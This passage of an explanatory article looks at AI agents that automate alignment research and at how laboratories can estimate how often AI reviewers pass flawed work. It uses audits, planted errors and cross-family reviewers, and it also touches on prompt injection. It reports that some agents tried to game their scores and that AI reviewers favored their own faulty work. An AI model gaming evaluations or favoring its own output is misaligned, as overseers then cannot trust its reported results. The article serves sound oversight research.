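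The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. It had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents trained small open models from other companies, and a separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. A method's overall score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so it scored zero if it failed to improve the model's result on even one benchmark.

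For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

That result shows that when experiments take few resources, they can make up for a lack of good judgment about which idea to try. It doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. They could test a method, see its score and try again, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the maximum of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

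On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In both studies, some agents tried to game the score. In the April study they did so in ways its designers had not foreseen, and in the August study a monitor found such attempts in 2.4% of runs.

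The "outside" scoring in August was not fully independent of Claude. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the open-ended audits. The judged text came from models such as Gemma and Llama, so Claude had no text of its own to favor. But if Claude misunderstands what honest behavior looks like, it could make the same mistake when designing a method and when judging the result.

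In another experiment, closer to the process that worries Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had used audits of the same kind to choose among its attempts, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

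### Following one claim through a pipeline

In the August study, Claude agents developed a training method meant to reduce deception in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The method uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement in them is true. The model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one.

The idea is the first thing to check, but asking a model whether the idea is promising adds little, since the models in *TASTE* mostly did about as well as guessing. Human experts are a better choice, but they also make mistakes. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. When an experiment takes 30 minutes on one processor, running it is easier than debating whether it will work.

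An expert is more useful for asking whether the experiment has the right target. Chen and colleagues define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false, and they treat lying on instruction as a separate problem. An idea could therefore pass every later check and do nothing about lies that a user requests. An expert may not propose a very different method, since the best human idea for this problem used the same basic mechanism as the agents' method.

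The laboratory has deterministic checks for the code. Automated tests can detect crashes and wrong calculations, and file permissions can keep an agent away from the held-out questions. In the August study, Claude monitors also checked the code for forbidden data and compared it with the written description, and any later edit required new approval. The experimental evidence for using a reviewer from another model family is strongest for code, because GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models passed substantially more of their own faulty programs than of other models'. None of these checks would catch code that correctly carries out a flawed plan.

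Held-out data is the main check on the experiment. Chen and colleagues showed why it matters by letting agents optimize for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack a model. The winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others for the same problem, meaning that performance on one of them got worse.

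The deception method achieved 82% of the possible improvement on the benchmarks that the agents optimized. In the open-ended audits, where 1 is the best score and 10 the worst, the average fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect score. The two scales aren't equivalent, but a reader who saw only the 82% would expect a much more honest model. A method from the middle of the rankings did about as well in the audits, at 5.4.

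Held-out data can't reveal a flaw in a definition that both sets of questions share, and it becomes less useful the more it is used. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they rightly treat the audits as the final test for those methods.

Next, someone has to interpret the lower deception score. The model may have become more honest, learned to correct only the kinds of false statement it saw in training, or started refusing more often. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, one version achieved 49% of the possible improvement on deception, but the automatic checks rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed achieved 23%.

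A model in a fresh session could suggest such explanations, especially if it has the experiment logs, but the evidence for relying on it is weak, since fresh-session reviews of code, tutorials and scripts missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. A reviewer from another model family may notice different problems, but it could accept the same mistaken explanation. Either reviewer is better used to propose further experiments, such as measuring refusals or testing whether the model lies when instructed to, because their results don't depend on the reviewer's opinion. A human expert should choose among the explanations, preferably one who hasn't done the analysis with the model.

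A program can compare every number in the write-up with the logs. Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method before seeing any results and kept that description unchanged, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale to fit the score.

Wording is harder to check than numbers. The results section of the blog version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, states that the reported methods preserve general capability, while the other version says they "largely" do. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten methods. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for deception and four other problems, but the test was too small for the automatic check to reject drops of that size. A program that only compared numbers would not flag either version. A reviewer in a fresh session, given the full results and asked to check each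 sentence against them, might notice the difference.

People make such changes too. Wen and colleagues describe the method they tried on Claude Sonnet 4 as one of the agents' top methods. It scored 0.78 on the original task. In a shorter summary, Anthropic calls it the most effective method, although the best score was 0.97.

The last step is to combine this result with others in a summary of the evidence. The held-out benchmark, the larger model and the audits all test the same method under the same definition of deception, so they are not three separate confirmations. If that definition is too narrow, all three will miss the problem.

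The effect of correlated errors on a safety assessment depends on the structure of its argument. Consider an assessment that cites ten results, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If any one result is enough to support the conclusion, independent errors are almost harmless, while perfectly correlated errors leave a 5% chance that all ten results are wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten, independent errors are worse, because they give about a 40% chance that at least one result is wrong, compared with 5% for perfectly correlated errors.

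No automatic check exists for this step. A program can list the datasets, code and judges that several papers share, and a human expert can look for shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a method from safety engineering that explicitly represents how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but such a network can include only the connections that someone has thought of. No experiment has yet measured how well experts or models find the missing connections in a body of alignment research.

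### Estimating a reviewer's false pass rate

The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark that measures whether a model can be trusted to do safety research on its own. Until there is one, a laboratory has to test its reviewer on the kind of work the laboratory does.

The first method is to plant a different known error in each of a set of reports that researchers have good reason to believe are sound. They might choose the best of several versions using their scores on the test questions, leave out failed runs, or let some test questions into the training data. The reviewer then sees these reports mixed with unaltered ones. If it accepts 20 of 100 flawed reports, its estimated false pass rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%. The unaltered reports show how much sound work it rejects.

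Planted errors can make a reviewer look better than it is. In Tsui's experiments, small models corrected most planted errors but very few of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. The second step is therefore to collect wrong results that the generator produced naturally. The laboratory can find them by replicating a random selection of the generator's work. It can also, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, give the generator research questions that people have answered since its training ended. The selection mustn't depend on what the reviewer accepted.

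The third step is to swap reviewers while keeping the reports the same. Suppose models A and B have both written flawed reports. Model A reviews them all, and so does model C, which comes from a third company:

| Reviewer | A's wrong results accepted | B's wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% |
| Model C | 35% | 25% |

Model A's acceptance rate is 20 points higher for its own wrong results than for model B's. Model C also accepts A's wrong results more often than B's, by 10 points, which suggests that A's errors are harder to spot. Difficulty doesn't explain the other 10 points of A's gap.

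Those 10 points could come from favoritism, or from mistakes that A makes both as writer and as reviewer. To find out, the laboratory can have model B rewrite A's flawed reports without changing the methods or results. If A then rejects more of them, it was probably responding to the writing. If nothing changes, A probably doesn't detect the flaws. The laboratory should also run A in both the original session and a fresh one, since that takes little extra effort.

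Finally, people should audit a random sample of the results that the reviewer accepted in normal use. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The auditors should be people who didn't work on the results with the model, and they need enough time and access to rerun the important parts.

Suppose auditors check 60 accepted results and find no errors. If a share p of all accepted results is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − p)^60, which equals 0.05 when p = 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out only error rates above about one in 20. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditors would need 299 results without an error.

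The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.0%. It also assumes that the 60 results are a random sample of everything accepted. Sixty results from one project may share code and be right or wrong together, which would make them much weaker evidence about other projects.

This limit applies to the share of accepted results that are wrong, not to the false pass rate, which is the share of wrong results that the reviewer accepts. Suppose the reviewer accepted 600 results and rejected 400. A 5% limit means that up to about 30 of the accepted results could be wrong. If 100 of the rejected results were wrong, the false pass rate could be as high as 30 out of 130, or 23%. If only 10 were wrong, it could be as high as 30 out of 40, or 75%. A clean audit may therefore show that the generator is good while revealing little about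 the reviewer, so the laboratory also has to audit a sample of the rejected results.

The laboratory has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the generator. This includes training the generator to produce output that the reviewer approves, because the generator may learn which errors the reviewer accepts. The laboratory should also keep the planted errors out of both models' training data.
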